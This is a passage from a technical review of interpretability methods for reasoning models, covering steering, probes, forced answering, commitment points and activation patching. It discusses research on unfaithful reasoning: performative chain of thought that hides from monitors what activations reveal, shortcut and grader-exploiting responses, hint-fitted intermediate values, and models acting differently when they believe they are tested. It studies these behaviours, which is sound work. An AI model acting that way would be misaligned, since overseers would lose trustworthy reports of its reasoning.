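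Kortukov and colleagues changed the behaviour of GPT-OSS 20B and two other reasoning models without editing their activations. They trained a probe to predict a model's eventual behaviour from its activations at the end of each sentence. Then they had the model write several candidates for each next sentence and kept the one with the highest predicted level of the desired behaviour. For GPT-OSS 20B, this changed two behaviours that activation steering could not, and worked about as well as steering on the other four.

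Since nothing inside the model was edited, the whole effect had to pass through the chosen sentences. The model had written those sentences itself, so the usual objection to planted text does not apply. In these tests, then, the outcome was often undecided when the reasoning began, and the model's own reasoning could shift it in either direction.

### Steering and then stopping

Cox and colleagues leave to future work an experiment that would steer the model during its reasoning but stop before the phrase that introduces the final answer. A stricter version would steer only at the last token of the prompt. If the answer still changed, the steering could not have acted on the answer directly.

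Even after the researcher stops editing activations, the model can still attend to the ones edited earlier when it writes its answer. To prevent this, the researcher can run the unedited model from the beginning on the finished reasoning. Any remaining change in the answer must have come through the text.

These experiments would still not distinguish a decision from a leaning, because both could lead the model to write reasoning that favours the steered answer. To tell them apart, the researcher has to keep the reasoning the same, for example by steering at the end of the prompt and then inserting the reasoning that the model wrote for the same question without steering. The model would still give the steered answer if the steering had produced a decision, but would mostly follow the inserted reasoning if it had produced only a leaning.

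| Experiment | Steering creates a decision | Steering creates a leaning that reasoning can reverse | Steering only pushes on the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer at the end of the prompt, then stop | Answer changes | Answer often changes | No change |
| Steer at the end of the prompt, then insert unsteered reasoning | Answer changes | Little change | No change |

Suppose that steering at every token changes 60% of answers, steering only at the end of the prompt changes 40%, and replacing the model's subsequent reasoning with reasoning written without steering reduces that 40% to 10%. The early signal would then be a cause of the answer, but most of its influence would depend on what the model wrote next. If the figure stayed at 40% after the replacement, the reasoning would be making little difference.

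If the edit changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because an edit at one token may be too weak or may also disturb other information that overlaps with the chosen direction. Han and colleagues planned for this when they tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B during its reasoning. They first steered it at the point where it writes its final answer, where an effect should be easiest to find. The answer did not change in any of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

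## When during the reasoning does the answer become fixed?

If a model only leans toward an answer when it starts reasoning, it must settle on one by the time it finishes writing. To find out where this happens, researchers check the model's answer after every sentence or paragraph of the reasoning. They either read the likely answer with a probe or use forced answering, which makes the model answer immediately. The commitment point is the point after which the forced answer no longer changes. Several researchers conclude that nothing the model writes after that point can have caused its answer.

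Part of this argument is sound. Activations at sentence 50 can't affect activations at sentence 20. If the decision to refuse was already fixed by sentence 20, and the belief "this is a test" first formed at sentence 50, the belief didn't produce the state at sentence 20.

However, the forced answer at sentence 20 comes from a separate run in which the model never wrote the rest. In the real run, the model answers after sentence 50 and can attend to the later sentences, so they could still change the answer or help keep it in place. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the tokens after an early commitment "cannot causally shape the answer".

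A representation that appears before a decision didn't necessarily cause it. A belief that appears at sentence 10, before a decision at sentence 20, may be a copy that the model doesn't use, or something in the prompt may have produced both the belief and the decision. A representation can also become readable long before the model uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found this delay during the training of Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints. Probes could read the variables studied after only 1,000 training steps, but steering along the probe's direction had essentially no effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

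### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning about graduate-level science.

One method was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the tokens' activations using those weights, and predicts the answer from the result. An ordinary linear probe reads only one token's activations. The researchers trained the attention probe on text cut off at random points so that it would work at any length. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe reached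 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, which is about chance.

For forced answering, the researchers ended the reasoning, started the answer for the model, and compared the probabilities of the four letters. They also gave the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the model's choice or returned "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it is already confident in. Their performativity rate is the average difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises and how fast the probe's (or the forced answers') does.

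| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU.

Averaging a slope over the whole reasoning gives the total rise, so the rate is roughly the gap between probe and monitor at the start minus the gap at the end. If the probe stays at 90% while the monitor climbs from 48% to 90%, the rate is 0.42. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be 0, even though the gap never closed.

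The monitor's accuracy also starts low by design, because it is instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" while the text is still going through the options. The probe can use anything in the activations that points to the correct option. Since DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU questions right, another strong model could predict many of its answers from the question alone. The gap between the two therefore measures how much the text discloses, which matters for monitoring, but not how much the text contributes to the answer.

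Stopping early tests that more directly. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. Much of the text was unnecessary for reaching the right answer, even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond.

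### Does backtracking reflect a real change?

If a model writes "Wait, that's wrong" when its answer is never in doubt, the remark is performative. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

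The paper concludes that turning points usually reflect real uncertainty. According to its abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which overstates a difference of about a factor of two. The comparison is also between different questions, and a hard question probably causes both lower confidence and more backtracking. The difference therefore doesn't show that any particular "Wait" came with a change of answer.

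At the level of single steps, the researchers found no consistent order between shifts in the probe's answer and turning points. They counted a shift when the probability of the probe's top answer changed by at least 20% between two steps, and checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the main text reports that turning points tend to come before shifts, but an appendix reports the opposite order on MMLU, with reconsiderations in 59% of the windows after a shift and 35% of the others. The results also changed substantially with the window and threshold.

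In a clearer example they give, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would be correct in Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning brought up the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The backtracking was real, and the answer was not yet fixed when the probe's confidence was 90%.

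### The largest jump

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the commitment point in individual chains of thought. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

They split each chain of thought into n sentences and built n + 1 prompts from it. Prompt i contains the question, the first i sentences, a marker that ends the reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The step confidence pᵢ is the highest probability that the model then gives to any answer, judged by the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

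i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

For gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually contributed far more than any other. The boundary came after 43–68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b but only 13–23% in Gemma, depending on the questions.

These sudden jumps are compatible with the gradual rise that Boppana and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond. If chains of thought jump at different points, their average rises smoothly, much as averaging smooths the readiness potential.

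Before the boundary, the models often had high confidence in an answer that they later dropped. Chains of thought with at least one such "mid-guess" were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens against 306). Separate samples of the same problem tended to go through the same mid-guesses, which suggests that these come from working on the problem rather than from noise. Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it. This is some evidence against the idea that backtracking signals real change, though an opening word is a cruder sign of backtracking than the changes of course Gemini marked.

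Scalena and colleagues found that where the boundary fell depended more on model family than on task difficulty. Their choice of examples may partly explain this. They kept only chains of thought where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 points. This excluded the easy questions that a model can answer immediately, which accounted for much of the performative reasoning on MMLU. They also dropped cases where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, such as 420 and 49. This overlap affected 57% of Gemma's chains of thought on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems.

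### Altering the text on either side

To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues raised or lowered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by 1 to 5, then forced an answer. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They write that the steps after the boundary seem to have "no causal influence" on the final answer. But altering half of the numbers in those steps changed the answer in 28% of runs and left it the same in 72%, with everything up to the boundary intact, so the later steps did have some influence. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the changes, because the software always picked the most likely token.

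The later text probably restates the answer several times, and if one of those restatements is altered, the model may copy it. Altering the later text can therefore change the answer, even though the model would have given the original answer without that text. The text up to the boundary was enough to produce the answer, but this doesn't show that the later text had no influence.

The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers deleted everything after the boundary when they altered the early numbers but kept the whole text when they altered the later ones. A fairer test would alter the early numbers and leave the original later text in place. The model could then copy its answer from where the later text restates it, and might keep that answer in far more than 61% of runs.

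Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested more directly whether reasoning still has an effect after the answer has settled. Qwen3-1.7B worked on 387 mathematics questions, and Vitenko forced an answer at every paragraph break. Vitenko counted the answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed, usually after about 540 tokens. The model then continued from the same text in different ways.

| What happened after the answer settled | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
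|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the reasoning and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Keep reasoning normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Keep reasoning, with steering that discourages rechecking | 53.0% | 588 |

Further reasoning added 3.9 percentage points compared with ending the reasoning and writing an answer, but most of it was unnecessary, since the steered model did about as well with a quarter of the tokens. Forcing an immediate answer can itself lower the score. The reasoning was the same in the first two rows, but the model scored 10 points higher when it could write out a response than when it had to fill in the answer immediately.

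### One chain of thought, seven commitment points

Suppose a model must choose between A and B, writes ten sentences of reasoning, and then answers A. A researcher makes the model answer before the first sentence and after each one, and records the probability of A each time. The remaining probability is that of B.

| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
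| Probability of A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The commitment point depends on the definition.

| Definition | Commitment point | Reasoning that comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Three forced answers in a row agree | Sentence 2, on B | 80% |
| Largest jump in the probability of A | Sentence 3 | 70% |
| Last switch, if a new answer must last for two sentences | Sentence 4 | 60% |
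| Last switch of the leading answer | Sentence 6 | 40% |
| A stays above 0.625, halfway between its first and last values | Sentence 7 | 30% |
| Largest jump in the probability of the leading answer | Sentence 8 | 20% |
| A stays above 0.9 | Sentence 9 | 10% |

Two of these definitions differ only in which answer's probability they track. B leads at the start with 0.70 and A leads at sentence 3 with 0.75, so a researcher who tracks whichever answer leads sees a rise of only 0.05. Scalena and colleagues define step confidence in their main text as confidence in any answer, but an appendix describes it as the probability of the final answer's first token. On this chain of thought, the main-text version puts the boundary at sentence 8, and the appendix version puts it at sentence 3.

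The model would have answered B if stopped after sentence 5, so something in sentences 6 to 8 brought it back to A. A researcher who picks sentence 3 as the point where the answer became fixed might miss this and conclude that the later sentences had no effect on it.

Published work uses several of these definitions. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer as fixed after its last switch. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses the first of five checkpoints from which one option keeps the lead, and finds that a model that reads images had settled by the midpoint in 33.8% of its errors. This method misses any switch that reverses before the next checkpoint. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists some token-saving methods that stop at a jump in probability and others that wait for consecutive answers to agree.

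Whether brief flips count as changes of answer also affects results in real data. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then return. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on numerical problems, 50.5% of the reasoning came after the last switch. Ignoring brief flips raised this share to 70.2%. For Qwen3-4B on search queries, ignoring them lowered the share from 64.7% to 44.7%. They also found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries. That average combines very different tasks. The answer never changed in 97.7% of cases where the model had to select a tool, but it stayed the same in only 19.4% of numerical problems.

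Datta and colleagues found that about half of the reasoning comes after the last switch in the model's forced answer. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model committed to an answer at that point, because a model that never settles could produce a similar result. Suppose the forced answer has the same 2% chance of switching after each of 100 sentences. On average, more than 40 sentences would still come after the last switch. A better test is to let the model continue many times from the supposed commitment point and count how often it ends with a different answer.

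### What forced answers and probes pick up

Forced answering interrupts the model's reasoning, which puts it in a situation that did not occur in the original run. Boppana and colleagues also tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first, while the probe remained accurate. It would be odd for the models to become less settled as they approached their answers. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may answer from whatever it is calculating at the time.

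Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase that prompts the answer can push a model to choose sooner than it otherwise would. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes a related limit, that its own measure depends on how the researcher words the possible answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises the problem of prompting in a guessing game where Luo and colleagues asked a model partway through which secret concept it had chosen. The reply shows which concept the model favours when asked, but the model may not have chosen one before then.

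Probes don't interrupt the model, but a probe may compute the answer itself. For example, if a model's activations at each option in a multiple-choice question carry signs of whether that option is correct, an attention probe could compare those signs and predict the answer before the model has compared them. Training on random labels, as Boppana and colleagues did, shows that the probe isn't memorising questions, but it doesn't rule out this kind of computation, because comparing the options wouldn't help the probe predict random labels.

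A weak probe, by contrast, can make the answer seem to become fixed later than it did. With only the linear probe, Boppana and colleagues would have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 has no readable answer until almost the end of its reasoning. Mendi and Bent found a similar late rise in probe performance when they tested whether a model would speak or stay silent. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as for a classifier given only the prompt. It became nearly perfect only at the end. Their experiments on cutting the reasoning short support the view that the decision formed late, but the early activations may have held it in a form that the probe couldn't read.

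A weak probe can also reverse the apparent order of a belief and a decision. One probe might detect the belief "this is a test" at sentence 12 and another might detect the refusal at sentence 20, when a better refusal probe could have detected the refusal at sentence 8. The order of detection is therefore weak evidence of which came first unless the researcher knows how sensitive each probe is at each point.

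A probe for whether a model has settled on its answer could also do fairly well from position in the text alone. A settled answer by definition stays settled, so the more text the model has written, the more likely it is to have settled. Scalena and colleagues checked for this by comparing their probe with a rule that stops every chain of thought after a fixed percentage of its length. The probe gave better accuracy for the same saving in tokens, so it was detecting more than position. Percentages also hide differences in length. The midpoint is 150 tokens into a 300-token chain of thought and 3,000 tokens into a 6,000-token one.

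### Early confidence as a warning sign

Early commitment may help find bad reasoning even if it doesn't show what caused the answer. Gai and colleagues forced several answers at each of 11 evenly spaced points in the reasoning and counted how many matched the final answer. They call a response prematurely confident if agreement does not rise clearly as the reasoning proceeds, which they define as a rank correlation below 0.4. A second model, o3-mini, then looked for flaws in the reasoning.

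Prematurely confident responses contained 2.8 times as many flaws on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. The ratio was 1.3 on law-school admission questions and only 1.1 on GPQA and on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems.

The cutoff can also misclassify responses. If agreement rises steadily from 90% to 100%, the rank correlation is 1, so the response counts as gradual even though the answer was nearly settled from the start. Gai and colleagues report that a second measure, which gives weight to early confidence, matched the first on more than 87% of responses.

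The flaw detector can also be wrong. The paper's example of a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning is a question about which idea someone named James would not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour option D and then chose A. That choice is consistent with the reasoning, because the question calls for rejecting an option James would favour.

They also trained models to become confident more gradually. On a hard arithmetic puzzle, this training produced 61.1% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy still improved by 24 points when they removed the part of the reward that gave credit for reaching the correct answer partway through. On competition problems with a misleading hint, a model trained this way mentioned the hint in 22.2% of responses, up from 15.2%. Training changes many things about a model at once, so this doesn't show that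 late commitment itself made the reasoning more honest.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested whether early confidence identifies responses that rely on a shortcut. In two of their three settings, they intervened on a hint and labelled a response a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. In the third, a shortcut was a response that passed only because of a flaw in the automatic grader. Early confidence often identified shortcuts, but its accuracy depended heavily on how confidence was measured. For mathematics problems with the flawed grader, the AUC was 0.941 when they measured how often sampled answers agreed and 0.100 when they used the probability of the correct answer. The second measure failed because the flaw rewarded certain wrong answers, so a model exploiting it was not becoming confident in the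 correct one.

### Does one signal predict the next?

Economists have a standard way to use timing without relying on the first appearance of a signal. A series X "Granger-causes" a series Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. For a chain of thought, a researcher could record a belief score bₜ and a decision score dₜ after each sentence, and compare two predictions of dₜ:

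- from d₁, …, dₜ₋₁ alone
- from d₁, …, dₜ₋₁ and b₁, …, bₜ₋₁

If the second is more accurate, the belief Granger-causes the decision. The researcher would then swap the two scores and repeat the test.

Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* describes a version of the Granger test for parts of a transformer, using depth in the network in place of time. Boppana and colleagues used a simpler test of the same kind when they looked for turning points after shifts in a probe's confidence. Their test doesn't account for each signal's own past, so a difficult stretch of reasoning with many shifts and many turning points could make either one appear to predict the other.

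The full test avoids that problem but not the others. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) recounts Judea Pearl's objection that Granger causality shows only whether one variable helps predict another, not what would happen if someone intervened. If a phrase in the prompt raises the belief score at sentence 5 and the decision score at sentence 8, the belief score will help predict the decision score even if the belief doesn't affect the decision. Noisy probes can produce the same result. When the decision probe misses information about the decision, a belief score that correlates with the decision supplies some of it, and so improves the prediction even if the belief is only a by-product.

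## How do interventions inside the network test the direction of cause?

A researcher can test whether a belief helped produce a decision by changing the belief inside the network and seeing what happens to the decision. The main tool is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Huang and Chang used it on their object-counting network.

### Direct and indirect effects

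Activation patching comes from mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how a treatment has its effect. In an example by Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to language models, with a neuron or an attention head (one of the separate attention mechanisms in a layer) in place of the aspirin.

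They studied gender bias in GPT-2 by comparing how likely the model was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she". After "The nurse said that", the probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it was 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a ratio of 13.1.

Let y(x, z) be this ratio, where x is the word in the prompt and z is the value of the neuron. The neuron has the value z₀ when the model reads "nurse" and z₁ when it reads "man". The three effects are

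total effect = y(man, z₁) / y(nurse, z₀) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z₀) / y(nurse, z₀) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z₁) / y(nurse, z₀) − 1.

The total effect in this example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the prompt but sets the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". This is called activation patching. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching ten of the 144 attention heads together had as much effect as patching all of them.

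Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. The effects don't have to add up this way, because both are measured from the unedited prompt. If changing either the word or the neuron is enough to change the output, each effect equals the total, and their sum is twice the total. If the output changes only when the word and the neuron both change, each effect is zero, so a small indirect effect doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant.

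### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
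3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one clean activation, h, at one token and layer. The model computes everything after it as usual.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of h = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of MLP layers, which process each token separately, recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

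Their averages hide a lot of variation. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the analysis and found a less stable pattern, which many individual facts didn't show. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring success can lead to different conclusions. They recommend swapping key words for similar ones, because some other methods may put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

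Researchers can also test which route an effect takes. Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the influence of those layers must have passed through the MLPs above them. Path patching extends this idea to single connections by changing what one component passes to another while keeping its other connections unchanged.

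### Why flipping the output isn't enough

Suppose a model refuses a request when the prompt contains a cue that signals a test, and complies when the cue is absent. A researcher copies the activations at layer 30 from the run with the cue into the run without it, and the model now refuses. The copied activations may contain the belief "this is a test", the decision to refuse, or both. Copying the decision alone would also have produced a refusal, so the result doesn't show whether the belief caused the decision.

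The last layer is the extreme case, because copying its vector always copies the prediction, no matter what produced that prediction. This explains the strong effect that Meng and colleagues found just before the output, which they called unsurprising.

A more precise patch changes only one variable at a site. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations in the two runs, the researcher replaces b with

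b + (v·a − v·b)v.

This gives b the same score as a along v and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Researchers call such patches interchange interventions when they use them to test a proposed causal diagram. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training it to make the patches produce the outputs that the diagram predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches that produce the predicted output.

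DAS alone doesn't establish the direction of cause. If its only training signal is whether the model refuses, it can succeed by finding a representation of the decision rather than the belief. The researcher needs separate evidence of what v represents, such as whether v still tracks the test cue when the model makes the same decision with and without the cue.

### Changing each variable and reading the other

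The definitions of upstream and downstream suggest a two-way test. The researcher changes the belief and reads the decision at a later site, then changes the decision and reads the belief at a later site. The earlier example with V and D showed why the first experiment can't distinguish a rationalisation from a common cause.

Suppose the belief is readable at layer 15 and the decision at layer 25, both at the last token of the prompt. In the first experiment, the researcher replaces the belief at layer 15 with its value from a matched prompt and reads the decision at layer 25. In the second, they replace the decision at layer 25, but they can't look for an effect at layer 15 of the same token, because information only moves up through the layers. They have to read the belief above layer 25 or at later tokens. To read it at layer 15 again, they must first let the model write some text.

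| Does changing the belief change the decision? | Does changing the decision change the later belief? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The belief is upstream of the decision |
| No | Yes | The belief is downstream of the decision |
| No | No | They share a common cause, the belief is an unused copy, or the edits failed |
| Yes | Yes | Each influences the other over time, or the edits changed both at once |

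A negative result counts only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Before concluding that the decision doesn't affect the belief, the researcher should show that their probe detects changes in the belief at the later site when they add or remove the test cue. They should also check that editing the decision changes what the model does.

If both answers are no, the researcher can look for the common cause. For example, they can change the prompt's formatting while holding the belief at its original value. If the decision still changes, formatting affects it without going through that belief. If formatting has no effect either, a failed edit or a second copy of the belief becomes more likely.

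When both answers are yes, repeating the second experiment with the generated text held fixed can show how the decision affects the belief. If the effect disappears, it passed through the text the model wrote. If the effect remains, the belief may be represented in two places, with an earlier copy that led to the decision and a later copy that the decision changed.

A positive result can also come from simple addition. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at layer 15 is usually still present at layer 25. If the belief and decision directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units along the belief direction raises the decision score by 3, even if no layer responds to the edit. The researcher can subtract this increase from the decision score and check that the model's behaviour also changes.

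Experiments described earlier come close to each half of this test. For the first half, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified a belief, and the model's choice shifted. For the second, Cox and colleagues steered models towards an answer, but they looked for changed beliefs in the written reasoning rather than in the activations.

#### Holding the decision fixed

In a variant, the researcher changes the belief but holds the decision at its value from the unedited run. This measures the belief's direct effect on the output, the part that doesn't pass through the decision. Suppose changing the belief raises refusals from 20% to 60%, but only to 25% when the decision is held fixed. Then five of the 40 percentage points bypass the decision the researcher identified, and the other 35 depend on letting it change.

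The decision, by definition, settles what the model will do, so there should be no direct effect. The remaining five points suggest that the researcher has found only part of the decision, or that the model decided again at a later token. The variant is therefore a useful check on the two-way test. If holding the supposed decision fixed doesn't reduce the change in output, the researcher was probably reading a copy of the decision that the model doesn't use.

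### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the answer came before the calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and the prompt said the user had got 4. The model can't easily compute this cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

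The researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside the model contribute to one another and to the output in a single run. In the graph, the user's suggested answer of 4 contributed to the 0.8, as did the information that the next step would be to multiply by 5. The model had worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. Someone reading only the text would think the 0.8 came from calculating the cosine.

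The suggested answer therefore influenced the model's belief about the cosine. This doesn't show that the model had decided on 4 before it wrote 0.8, because the 4 was already in the prompt. The model may have produced 0.8 from the hint and then multiplied to get its final answer. A researcher could change the written 0.8 to 0.6 and let the model finish. If it answers 3, the written value still affects the answer, even though the model chose that value to fit the hint. If it still answers 4, the hint affects the answer in some way that doesn't depend on the written value.

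### Sufficient or necessary

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. In denoising, which includes causal tracing, the researcher copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the activations they replaced are necessary for it.

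The two tests can disagree, as a model with two activations, A and B, that carry the belief "this is a test" illustrates.

| How the model decides | Copy A alone into a run without the belief | Remove A alone from a run with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses if A or B is active | It starts to refuse | It still refuses |
| It refuses only if both are active | It still complies | It stops refusing |

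In the first row, denoising suggests that A controls refusal, while noising suggests that A is irrelevant. In the second row, the results are reversed. A researcher who ran only one test would misunderstand how the model decides, but the two results together identify the rule.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such disagreements. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two runs, while the effect of removing it depends on its value in the run being edited. If a component adds 5 to the refusal score for every prompt, patching it from one prompt to another does nothing, but removing it lowers the score by 5. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

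Researchers often overlook this distinction in published claims. Joshi and colleagues give the example of researchers who patch a component, see the behaviour change, and conclude that they have found "the" mechanism. The patch shows that the component can change the behaviour, but other components may be able to do the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on models' internals, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

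*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, offers noising to test necessity, denoising to test sufficiency, and a third mode that sets activations to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends showing that patching restores the behaviour, that removal destroys it, that a simpler circuit can replace the original, and that the effects hold on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

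### Backup components

Removing a component can have little effect because another one takes over. Suppose a component contributes 2.0 to the gap between a model's scores for refusing and complying. When a researcher removes it, a later component that had contributed nothing contributes 1.6, so the gap falls by only 0.4. The removal test would measure only a fifth of the first component's normal contribution.

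McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. In their examples, replacing the output of one attention layer during factual recall made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. Compensation was usually partial, so removing a layer still reduced the answer's score on average.

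Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. Their formula is

self-repair = change in the output score − change in the component's direct effect.

In the example above, this is −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6. They found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

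Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation. A model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before computing the output. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the rest of the vector ends up larger. This increases the remaining support for the answer even though no other component has changed its output.

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found little sign of switching. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 parts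 they tested, the contribution was close to a straight line,

E(λ) = c + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is halfway between its values for a true and a false statement, and −1 when it is reversed. In 52 of the 68, the slope γ was negative. These "counterweights" usually oppose the verdict in a normal run and oppose it less as the signal weakens. If c is 0.2 and γ is −0.8, for instance, the contribution is −0.6 in a normal run, 0.2 at the halfway point and 1.0 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who looked only after removing the signal would think that a backup had switched on.

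These results come from one task and one position in the text, so switching backups may exist elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small with supposed backup heads. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

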